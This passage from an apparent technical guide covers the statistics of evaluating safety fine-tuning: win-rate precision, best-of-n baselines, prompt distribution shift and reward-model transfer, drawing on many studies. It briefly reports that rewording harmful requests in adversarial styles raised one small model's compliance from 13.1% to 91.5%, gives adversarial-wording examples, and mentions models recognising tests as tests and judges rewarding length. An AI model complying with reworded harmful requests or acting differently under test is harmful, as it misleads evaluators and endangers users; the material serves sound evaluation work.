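*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) shows why a developer may need a second baseline. It describes a patch meant to restore safety after fine-tuning. The main measure compares the patched model with the fine-tuned checkpoint, and a secondary measure compares it with the original instruction-tuned model. As a hypothetical example, if fine-tuning lowers a safety score from 90 to 70 and the patch raises it to 80, the patched model scores 10 points above the checkpoint but still 10 points below the original.

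A developer can't derive the win rate between two models from each model's win rate against a third. In the invented scores below, the trained model beats the checkpoint on two of three prompts, and the checkpoint beats the previous release on two of three, yet the previous release beats the trained model on two of three.

| Prompt | Trained model | Starting checkpoint | Previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
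| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the safety case claims an improvement on the previous release, the developer must therefore run that comparison directly.

### How precise the win rates are

Another sample of 1,000 prompts would give slightly different win rates. If the developer draws prompts independently, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the in-domain result, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the in-domain result is 80% plus or minus 2.5 points and the out-of-domain result is 70% plus or minus 2.8 points.

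This formula works when every result is 0 or 1. For ties, soft win rates or averages of several answers, Miller instead divides the standard deviation of the per-prompt results by √n.

Both formulas understate the error if prompts come in related groups. Suppose the developer wrote 50 templates for the out-of-domain set and filled in each one 20 times. One template might ask for the side effects of a drug, with a different drug each time. A model that answers well about one drug will probably answer well about others, so the 20 prompts provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

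Suppose the correlation between results from the same template is 0.2. Write σ² for the variance of one prompt's result. Each prompt shares its template with 19 others, and its covariance with each is 0.2σ². Adding these covariances to the prompt's own variance gives

variance of the win rate = (σ²/n) × (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.8 × σ²/n

The factor of 4.8 is the design effect, which means the 1,000 prompts are as informative as 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent prompts. The margin grows from 2.8 to 6.2 points, so the confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

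Adding templates would help much more than adding prompts per template. With 40 prompts from each of the 50 templates, the developer would have 2,000 prompts but an effective sample of only 227. With 10 prompts from each of 100 templates, the total would stay at 1,000 prompts, but the effective sample would be 357 and the margin of error 4.8 points.

Grouping matters in real evaluations too. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on reading-comprehension tests with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

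The developer has to estimate the correlation from the results. Miller's formula does this by adding up how far results from the same group vary together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, repeatedly resamples whole groups and measures how much the overall result changes. A single correlation such as 0.2 is a simplification, since some templates may produce more uniform results than others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's formula still estimates the right variance in that case.

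The 10-point drop between the two prompt sets has a margin of error of 3.8 points if all prompts are independent. The margin rises to 6.7 points after accounting for the templates in the out-of-domain set, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

Smaller improvements take more comparisons to detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, but only 37 if the true win rate is 70%. Both figures assume independent comparisons.

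None of these margins accounts for the judge's errors, which need a separate correction, or for differences between the test prompts and the population the claim covers.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

The starting checkpoint can reach an 80% win rate without further training if the developer uses best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

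Suppose the checkpoint writes five answers to a prompt. The developer puts four in one group and keeps the fifth as the opponent. All five come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The highest-scoring answer is therefore in the group of four with probability 4/5, and the best of four wins 80% of the time. In general, the best of n answers beats a fresh answer n/(n + 1) of the time, provided the same judge is used for selection and comparison and there are no ties.

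A similar calculation gives the KL divergence from the checkpoint. Let u be the share of the checkpoint's answers that score below a given answer. For a fresh answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n over those answers,

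KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats.

| Answers per prompt | Win rate against a fresh answer | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.31 |
| 99 | 99% | 3.61 |

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives both formulas as exact when scores vary continuously. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general they are upper bounds. In one of their examples, a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely. The two answers being compared are then often identical, and best-of-four has a win rate of 71.9% at 0.46 nats. For long answers, where exact repeats are rare, the formulas are usually close.

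Neither derivation depends on the quality of the answers. If a judge gave every possible answer a fixed random score, with no ties, best-of-four would still win 80% of comparisons under that judge, although people would see no improvement. Beirami and colleagues also ran calculations with brevity as the reward. The shortest of four answers also beats a fresh one 80% of the time if no lengths tie.

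A trained model answers new test prompts without using the judge, so an 80% win rate on them shows that it learned something about what the judge rewards. It could have learned to be accurate, or just to write answers of the length that the judge scores highly.

Comparing with best-of-n also helps interpret the drop from 80% to 70%. Best-of-four would win 80% on both prompt sets, because it picks the response the judge scores highest on every prompt. By the judge's scores, the trained model matches best-of-four in-domain but falls between best-of-two and best-of-three out-of-domain. Since this comparison uses only the judge's scores, it can't show whether the judge became less accurate.

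The trained model may have moved much further from the checkpoint than best-of-four. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. If the trained model's KL divergence were 15 nats, it would be more than 20 times that of best-of-four at the same win rate. A larger KL divergence alone would not show over-optimisation, because training can change a model in ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

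The best-of-four comparison is more informative with an independent judge. If one judge selects the best of four checkpoint answers and another compares it with a fresh one, the win rate can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how far the judges agree. The developer could therefore have the independent judge compare both the best-of-four answers and the trained model's answers with the checkpoint's. If best-of-four won 70% of these comparisons and the trained model won only 55%, training would have improved the answers less than simple selection did, even though both won 80% under the training reward model.

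## Choosing prompts inside and outside the training domain

The developer's 1,000 out-of-domain prompts could be slightly longer questions on familiar topics, or requests for dangerous information disguised as fiction. The 700 wins would mean something different in each case, so the developer has to record how the prompts differ from the training prompts and by how much.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose the training prompts are short English questions about household problems, such as how to clean mould off a wall. The developer could test six kinds of shift.

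| Shift | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| New topic | A short question about filing a tax return |
| New task | A request to turn a cleaning guide into a quiz |
| New format or length | A question about mould at the end of a 2,000-word email |
| Adversarial wording | A request for a way to make toxic gas, phrased as a safety question |
| Later date | A question about a product launched after the developer collected the training data |
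| Agentic context | An instruction to order cleaning supplies through a shop's website |

Many test sets differ from the training data in several ways at once. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, which differ from the posts in topic, length and style. If quality falls on such a set, it is unclear which difference caused the drop. In further experiments, the researchers changed one feature at a time. They trained on posts below the median length of 245 words and tested on longer ones, trained on posts with below-median sentiment and tested on more positive ones, and trained on a relationships forum and tested on other forums.

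Rewording alone can change results drastically. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, rephrased harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those rephrased in the most effective style. The 91.5% figure is the worst of 20 results, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would comply in ordinary use. When a style encodes the request, low compliance may also mean that the model failed to decode it, not that it refused.

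A later-date prompt set needs prompts written after the developer collected the training data, so that data is unlikely to contain exact copies of them. An agentic prompt set needs a judge that can assess actions, because a reward model given only the final message would miss that the agent had ordered the wrong product.

### Distance from training and from use

For each prompt set, the developer should document the distance from the trained model's training prompts, from the reward model's training prompts, and from the traffic expected in deployment. Suppose again that the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts are half legal and half medical questions. An invented record might read:

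| | Legal questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the trained model's training prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the reward model's training prompts | 8% | 0% |
| Share of expected deployment traffic | 2% | 15% |
| Wins | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 |

Law and medicine are both new to the trained model, but only medicine is new to the reward model. The 50% win rate on medical questions could therefore mean that training didn't improve the model's medical answers, or that the reward model can't distinguish better medical answers from worse ones. Because users will ask about medicine more often than law, the developer should have doctors label some of the medical pairs before interpreting the result.

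Topic counts are a crude measure of distance. A common alternative uses an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the lists, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used averaged embeddings to compare four test sets with the prompts from supervised fine-tuning:

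| Test set | Similarity to the training prompts |
|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind (in-domain) | 0.134 |
| AlpacaEval, instructions from several public datasets | 0.079 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.023 |
| Sequential Instructions, which ask for several steps in one prompt | 0.150 |

By this measure, the Sequential Instructions prompts are closer to the training prompts than the in-domain prompts are. Their subjects are familiar, but the tasks are harder, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture this difficulty. A developer should therefore also record each prompt's length, language, format and number of steps, and who wrote it.

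The average similarity might also barely change if 100 of the 1,000 test prompts were copied from the training set. Finding the training prompt closest to each test prompt, and reading the closest pairs, would reveal the copies.

"New to the trained model" usually means new to the training run being examined. LLaMA, the base model in both of these studies, had already been trained on a large body of web text, so news articles were outside only the fine-tuning data. The comparison is fair because the starting checkpoint shares this earlier training, but a developer shouldn't describe such prompts as unlike anything the model has seen.

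To check how much the test prompts differ from deployment prompts, the developer can sample traffic from a previous release or a pilot and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier is right much more than half the time on equal numbers of each, the sets differ, and the prompts it classifies most confidently may show how. Separately, the model being tested may recognise test prompts as tests.

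### Why held-out prompts are still in-domain

*Safety Direction Adapter* splits prompts in a common way. The researchers shuffled the prompts of each of 15 public benchmarks, used about 60% to fit their safety patch and kept about 40% for evaluation. Their headline results use only the held-out prompts. The split guards against memorising individual prompts, but the held-out prompts are still in-domain because they come from the same populations as the fitting prompts.

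Prompts from one benchmark tend to share authors, harm categories and phrasing. Suppose every harmful prompt in a benchmark starts with "Write a tutorial on". A patch that made the model refuse all tutorials would score perfectly on the held-out 40%, but the model might still answer the same requests when users phrased them as questions. To test a distribution shift with the same data, a developer could hold out one whole benchmark, fit on the other 14, and repeat this for each benchmark.

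Newly written prompts can also be in-domain. Kirk and colleagues generated new prompts for their in-domain test of instruction-following, using the same procedure that had produced the training prompts. The test prompts therefore didn't overlap with the training prompts, but they came from the same population.

A test set also loses some value if the developer uses it to make choices. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test prompts out of weight updates but had already used them to check earlier exploratory runs. They call for independent test sets to confirm their results. Kirk and colleagues chose their models using only in-domain validation prompts, reasoning that a developer would not normally have out-of-domain data at that stage.

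### Reddit posts, news articles and instructions

Kirk and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Their design is still useful. For each task they compared three ways of producing answers:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starting from the SFT model, with a KL penalty.
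- Best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

The SFT model is the starting checkpoint here, and the RLHF model is the trained model. For summarisation, the in-domain prompts were Reddit posts and the out-of-domain prompts were CNN and Daily Mail articles. For instruction-following, the researchers took existing models from AlpacaFarm, a project for studying training from feedback, and tested them on new AlpacaFarm prompts and two out-of-domain sets, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. They expected Sequential Instructions to be the harder shift.

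GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference answer, written by a person for summaries and by an older OpenAI model for instructions. It also compared the models' answers head to head. GPT-4 was not the reward model used in training, so the results don't show what that reward model's win rates would have been.

From the comparisons with reference answers, the researchers calculated the generalisation gap:

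generalisation gap = in-domain win rate − out-of-domain win rate

On summarization, best-of-16 outperformed RLHF, which outperformed SFT, on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. On instruction following, RLHF did best and SFT worst on every test set. The gap between performance inside and outside the training domain was about equal across methods on AlpacaEval, but much smaller for RLHF than for SFT on Sequential Instructions.

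RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than in-domain, even though the two models had similar generalisation gaps. The researchers concluded that RLHF beat SFT in absolute terms on every set, but relative to in-domain performance it generalised better than SFT only on the hardest shift, and similarly or slightly worse on easier ones.

The meaning of a gap therefore depends on the opponent. The hypothetical developer's win rate against the starting checkpoint dropped from 80% to 70%, which measures how much the model's advantage over that checkpoint shrank. This gap would miss any decline that both models shared. Comparing both models with reference answers would reveal such a decline, provided the references were equally good on both prompt sets.

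The generalisation gap also depends on the judge. As a check, people and GPT-4 compared both models' summaries with the reference summaries on 25 prompts from each set.

| Judge and model | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| GPT-4, SFT | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| People, RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 points |
| People, SFT | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

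RLHF generalised better than SFT when GPT-4 judged the outputs, but worse when people did. With 25 prompts, a 30% win rate has a margin of error of about 18 points, so neither ranking is reliable. The reversal still shows why a developer needs human labels on every prompt set, not just the in-domain one.

In the experiments that changed one feature at a time, the researchers used OPT, another family of open models, and scored the answers with a LLaMA-based reward model. At the largest model size, best-of-n again beat RLHF and RLHF beat SFT, in-domain and on all three shifts.

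These measurements concern quality, such as whether a summary includes the most important points, and none of them counted harmful answers. A safety case could cite them as evidence that quality improvements can carry over to new prompts, but not that safe behaviour does. The researchers also found that RLHF made answers to the same prompt much less varied, which a win rate based on one answer per prompt can't show.

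### Measuring safety on familiar and new prompts

Janiak and colleagues extended this design to safety in a paper for the student workshop at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They also started from LLaMA 7B with supervised fine-tuning, but then trained on a mix of ordinary instructions and safety data. They tested PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm Kirk and colleagues used, along with DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from feedback without a separate reward model. Llama 3.1 70B judged safety and factual accuracy separately.

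The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (in-domain) | BeaverTails (out-of-domain) | DataAdvisor (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

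A developer with only the in-domain results would have judged KTO slightly safer than PPO. But on DataAdvisor, the KTO model gave harmful answers 17 times as often as the PPO model. DataAdvisor was the worst set for SFT but the best for PPO, so the sets' order of difficulty depends on the model.

The KTO model scored better on factuality but worse on safety outside its training domain. The judge rated its answers at least as factual as the reference answers on 79.7% of in-domain instructions and 85.8% of Sequential Instructions. A developer who tested only factuality would have missed the rise in harmful answers. These percentages count ties as full wins, so they are not comparable with win rates that count ties as half wins.

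Part of the safety gap may come from how the researchers built the in-domain set. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that had one safe and one unsafe answer in the dataset, but tested on prompts for which both answers were safe. These test prompts may be easier to answer safely. The SFT model had not trained on the safety data, so none of the three sets is in-domain for it.

Human annotators agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts, but the answers they checked came from four other language models. Their agreement suggests that the judge is generally reliable, but not that it is accurate on answers from the models trained with these methods.

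### Training on one dataset and scoring on others

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a transfer test scored by a reward model. The paper's method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the choice of each next word using a separate value function, which estimates how much reward the finished answer will earn. The researchers trained the value function on SHP, a dataset of Reddit-style prompts. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on HarmfulQA, which contains prompts designed to draw harmful answers. Their method earned the highest average reward on both.

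The comparison between methods is sound within each prompt set, but average rewards aren't comparable between sets, so the difference between them doesn't measure a generalisation gap. A developer who copied this design could use the same scores to compute a win rate against the unmodified model on each set.

The reward model that scored the transfer test had also supplied the rewards for training the value function, so the scores were not an independent check. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the gains held under a different reward model, but the transfer results use only the original one. The design also establishes only that the test prompts were new to the value function. HH-RLHF is a popular public dataset, so a developer would need to check whether the reward model had trained on it. A higher reward on HarmfulQA could come from better refusals or from more helpful answers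 to harmful requests, and distinguishing between them would require harm labels.

### Reporting each set separately

Latif and colleagues give an example of what pooling can hide. They tried several methods to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. One was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Another was their own, ESPG, which tries random changes to the model's weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. They tested each method on 100 prompts each from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, with eight answers per prompt. The table gives the change in the share of unsafe answers, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

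| Method | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.3 (−3.5 to +0.8) | +0.9 (−1.9 to +3.9) | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| ESPG | −3.6 (−5.8 to −1.6) | −7.4 (−11.0 to −3.9) | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |

GRPO's effects on the two suites have opposite signs, but both intervals include zero. The effects differ by 2.2 points, with a margin of roughly 3.6, so the difference could be noise. These results don't establish that GRPO helped on one suite and did harm on the other. The pooled result isn't sufficient on its own either, because it makes an increase of more than 1.6 points look unlikely, while an increase of 3.9 points on SORRY-Bench remains plausible. The evidence is also limited because each method had one training run and the same model judged answers in training and in the test.

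A pooled win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. The hypothetical developer's model wins on 1,500 of the 2,000 prompts in its two sets, or 75%. Suppose another model wins on 78% of 1,800 in-domain prompts and 65% of 200 out-of-domain prompts. Its pooled win rate is higher, at 76.7%, even though it did worse on both kinds of prompts.

A weighted average makes sense if the weights match the mix of prompts in deployment. If 90% of traffic resembled the in-domain prompts and the rest resembled the out-of-domain ones, the expected win rate would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%. But the other 10% of traffic could cause most of the harm, so the developer should still report the out-of-domain win rate separately.

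Reporting a win rate for each set of prompts requires larger samples. If the developer divided the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts into five sets of 200, a 70% win rate on one set would have a margin of error of 6.4 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 323 independent prompts per set. Even if the true rate were 70% on all five sets, the lowest result would average about 66%. The developer should therefore fix the sets and their sizes in advance, and should not conclude from the lowest result alone that the true rate is lower on that set.

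The results for each prompt set should also include the number of missing answers. In a wider audit by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to 63.8% of AILuminate prompts and 82.1% of SORRY-Bench prompts. On AILuminate, 18.3% of its final answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered that rate to 11.7% without any change in the model's behaviour.

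A small gap between prompt sets is meaningful only if the developer has measured it precisely. Win rates of 80% and 78% on 1,000 independent prompts each give a gap of 2 points with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true gap could be more than 5 points. If the true gap is small, the judge prefers the trained model about as often on new prompts as on familiar ones, which is useful evidence that training didn't help only on prompts like those it used.

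A model that wins 50% of comparisons on both prompt sets has no gap between its win rates, because training improved nothing on either set. A gap can also be small because the new prompts hardly differ from the old ones, or because the judge rewards a superficial feature, such as length, that training increased on both sets. The reward model's accuracy on new prompts needs a separate test. A gap of zero on legal and medical questions would still leave adversarial wording, later dates and agentic use untested.

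## Testing whether the reward model's judgements hold on new prompts

The developer's 700 out-of-domain wins are useful evidence only if the reward model still ranks better answers above worse ones on those prompts. It was trained on a particular collection of prompts and answers, so its rankings may be less accurate on other prompts. The developer can check this by asking people to label some of the same answer pairs, then use the reward model's measured errors to correct the win rate.

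### Why judgements fail to transfer

Some preferences are right only for certain kinds of prompt. If most of the training prompts asked for help with household problems, labellers probably chose the more detailed answer most of the time. A reward model that learned to reward detail would then score detailed answers too highly when a user wants a single sentence. Similarly, an assistant should refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but not how to kill an enemy in a video game. A chatty tone may reassure a nervous beginner but would look out of place in a letter to a court.

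*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models change their preferences when the prompt changes. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to a different answer. In one task, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suited a prompt that requested a precise legal definition, while a long, casual answer suited one that requested an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

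A reward model that ignored these differences would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because if it always scored answer A above answer B, it would be right on the prompt written for A and wrong on the prompt written for B. The most accurate of the 24 reward models tested got 70.0% right. A different model did best on the harder task of picking the right answer out of four, scoring 49.3% where guessing gives 25%.

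Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. A developer could run the same check without human labels by rewording the out-of-domain prompts for the judge and counting how many of the 700 wins remain wins. This would expose unstable verdicts, which are clearly unreliable, but not verdicts that are consistently wrong. The benchmark is limited to synthetic prompts and answers in English, and the right answer depends on style, not correctness.

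Reward models can also rely on surface cues, such as length and formatting, instead of quality. If longer answers were usually better in the preference data, a reward model could predict most labels by favouring length. That shortcut fails on prompts where the longer answer is no better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation scored 4.48, a version that wrongly said "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

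To measure the effect of style, the researchers collected right and wrong answers to 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. They prepared each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. The table gives the accuracy of three of the nearly 40 models they tested.

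| Reward model | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it did worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. SOLAR did better when the right answer was plainer, so a developer can't assume that every judge favours elaborate answers. These results date from 2024, and the researchers designed many of the errors to be subtle. A judge may be more accurate when comparing two models whose answers differ more in substance.

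The new topic may also be missing from the preference data. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on mathematics problems. The models were right 97% of the time on new problems from the same dataset, but only about 51% of the time on general chat and code, which is little better than guessing.

A judge that picks at random produces a win rate near 50%, however good the trained model is. The developer's 70% out-of-domain win rate therefore makes random picking unlikely, but the judge could still be relying on a surface cue.

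### Prompt shift and response shift

New prompts usually lead to new kinds of answers, so a fall in the reward model's accuracy could come from the prompts or the answers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed the two separately. They tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on the kind of English summaries it had learned from. They then translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the three languages.

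They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model is right on about 80 of every 100 pairs where it gives its preferred answer an 80% chance of being better. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pairs with similar confidence.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
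| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Response shift was worse than prompt shift for both accuracy and calibration. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and raised calibration error by 5.5 points. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points and slightly improved calibration.

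In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the answers. When they altered the answers slightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. When they garbled the answers heavily, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original answers. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because the reward model's confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong. Overconfidence can also make the soft win rate exaggerate the trained model's advantage.

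Replacing the prompts with random words reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This suggests that the reward model was judging summaries largely without using the posts they summarised, so the small drop may not show robustness. A reward model that works this way could recognise fluent writing but would not detect that a fluent summary was of the wrong post. It would also do badly on RMGAP, where only the prompt determines which answer is right.

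The finding that response shift is worse comes from one reward model, one task and artificial changes. It may not hold for a shift from household questions to medical ones, where the reward model needs new knowledge to compare the answers. In a safety case, the developer should test the reward model on the actual new prompts and answers together. If accuracy is low, they can look for the cause by having people label an older model's answers to the same prompts. High accuracy on the older model's answers would point to response shift.

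LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone. Their energy score is −ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. High scores give low energy, which they treat as a sign of familiarity. Given one shifted pair and one familiar pair, guessing would rank the shifted pair as less familiar 50% of the time. The energy score did so 63% of the time when only the prompts had changed, and 73% when only the answers had.

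The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't cancel in the energy score, so a prompt could look familiar only because its constant is high. The energy score might help a developer decide which pairs to label first, but it can't replace the labels.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward model computes its scores also affects how well it transfers. An explicit reward model has a separate layer that outputs the score. An implicit reward model takes its score from a language model's probabilities. Rearranging the formula that *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) gives for the ideal trained model yields

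score = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

Any language model trained with DPO can therefore also score answers, even though its developer never built a separate reward model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models. They trained both types on each of three preference datasets, using three small language models, and tested every reward model on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of training dataset and language model, accuracy fell from 76.6% on a model's own dataset to 66.3% on the others for explicit models, and from 76.7% to 63.5% for implicit ones. A developer who tested each model only on its own dataset would have had no reason to prefer either type.

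The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table covers explicit reward models built on Gemma-2B. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's choices between language models' answers, while HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena contain people's choices.

| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
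| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback was almost 20 points less accurate when tested on HH-RLHF. Part of that drop arose because HH-RLHF is harder to predict, as even the model trained on it reached only 70.4%. The UltraFeedback model scored about 12 points below that model, and this gap is the loss from training on different data. There was no such loss on Chatbot Arena, where the UltraFeedback model did as well as the one trained on Chatbot Arena itself. A developer should therefore compare out-of-domain accuracy both with in-domain accuracy and with a measure of what is achievable on the new prompts, such as how often labellers agree with one another.

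Razin and colleagues explain part of the difference between implicit and explicit reward models. An implicit model raises an answer's score by making its exact words more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, this can lower the probability, and therefore the score, of a paraphrase. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

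One test used prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. In the training data, the preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

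An alternative explanation was that implicit models perform poorly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. An experiment tested this explanation using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but couldn't write any correct routes.

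Explicit models do not keep their advantage under every kind of shift. Razin and colleagues also trained both types on UltraFeedback, using six language models.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so neither type is a safe default for every new domain. The researchers leave the reason for this difference to future work. Lin and colleagues' test sets were mainly chat, question answering and summaries, which may be why they found such a consistent advantage for explicit models.

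A developer who trained with DPO should not use the trained model's own implicit reward to compute the win rate. That reward increases with the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting checkpoint. The average of this logarithm is never negative over the trained model's answers, where it equals the KL divergence from the checkpoint, and never positive over the checkpoint's answers. The trained model would therefore get the higher average score on every prompt, whatever the quality of its answers.

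### What benchmark scores can tell a developer

A developer might cite a reward model's score on a public benchmark instead of collecting new labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the stricter benchmarks. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four.

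Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of the drop, because RewardBench 2 also compares each right answer with three wrong ones instead of one. If a judge prefers the right answer to each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will prefer the right answer to all three only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time.

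Accuracy also varied by task. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers, 96.7% on safety, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The safety score may be limited evidence for a safety case, because those comparisons mix answers that comply with a request and answers that don't. A reward model could do well on them and still miss a dangerous detail in an answer that otherwise looks cautious.

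The benchmark is a good guide for choosing a reward model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from one language model, on tasks that included mathematics, code and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

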